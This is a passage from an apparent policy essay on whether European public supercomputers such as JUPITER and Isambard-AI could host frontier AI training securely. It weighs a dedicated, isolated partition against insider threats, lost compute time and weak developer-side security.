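SL4 adds confidential computing and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. Confidential computing is difficult on today's public machines because, on Nvidia chips of this generation, it relies on a protected virtual machine, whereas Isambard-AI runs users' programs on bare metal. Limits on outgoing data are easier. If a device let only 50 kilobits a second out of the building, copying a 200-gigabyte model would take a year. Text logs could still leave, and training data could come in at full speed. The developer would collect the finished model on an encrypted disk, under supervision.

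SL5 is unrealistic for a shared machine, since its isolated network would rule out taking jobs over the internet.

### The case for a dedicated partition

A host could protect part of its machine much better than the rest. Jülich, for example, could set aside 4,000 of JUPITER's 24,000 chips for one developer at a time, with their own login nodes, storage, encryption keys and network switches. The partition would block outgoing connections, and a small group of vetted administrators would run it. Between projects, they would erase the disks and reinstall the software.

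This would remove the danger that most distinguishes a public supercomputer from a private one, which is that thousands of other people have valid accounts. A flaw like Copy Fail would still need fixing, but a stranger with an ordinary login could not reach the computers where it mattered. The leading AI companies already train on large blocks of rented chips, so renting does not in itself rule out good security.

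Teams using the European machines have also done parts of this before. To improve speed, CSCS gave Apertus its own queue and moved its training text to separate storage. In Bristol, Watson and colleagues closed off a group of Isambard-AI's nodes and isolated their network traffic with no measurable loss of speed.

The partition would be large enough to be useful, because 4,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak for 90 days would supply 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just over the AI Act's threshold. Few European developers have both the skill to use that much compute and weights they need to keep secret, so one partition might serve all of them in turn.

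### The case against it

The partition would still be exposed to insiders, the hardest attackers to stop. It would share a building, a cooling system, hardware suppliers and probably some senior staff with the rest of the machine. On Isambard-AI, anyone with the global administrator role could presumably reach the partition unless HPE changed its management software. Separating the tenants from one another would solve most of the SL2 problem but only some of the SL3 problem, because SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats.

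A protected partition also reveals where the valuable models are, whereas attackers on the open machine have to find one worthwhile project among hundreds.

If the 4,000 chips stood idle for a month between projects, the public would also lose 2.9 million GPU-hours, almost six awards of 500,000 hours, on machines whose operators already turn applicants away. Lending the idle chips to other users would give outsiders access again and force staff to repeat the cleaning. Academic hosts also have to compete with companies for experienced security engineers, and a team that can watch for intruders at all hours needs more than a handful.

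The developer may be the weakest part of the security arrangement. A start-up of thirty people can't easily vet its own engineers, secure their laptops and keep every copy of the weights inside the partition. An attacker who found JUPITER too difficult to breach would go after the start-up instead, and the public money spent on the partition would have bought very little protection.

These objections are serious, but how much they matter depends on the security level. A partition could probably bring JUPITER or Isambard-AI close to SL3 if the host also vetted its administrators and made the developer meet the same standard. Either machine would need different hardware to reach SL4, so a developer worried about the intelligence services of a major state should train elsewhere. The gigafactories are better candidates for higher security because nobody has bought their chips or designed their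 networks yet, and separate switches, storage and limits on outgoing data cost far less in a new building than in one full of running jobs.
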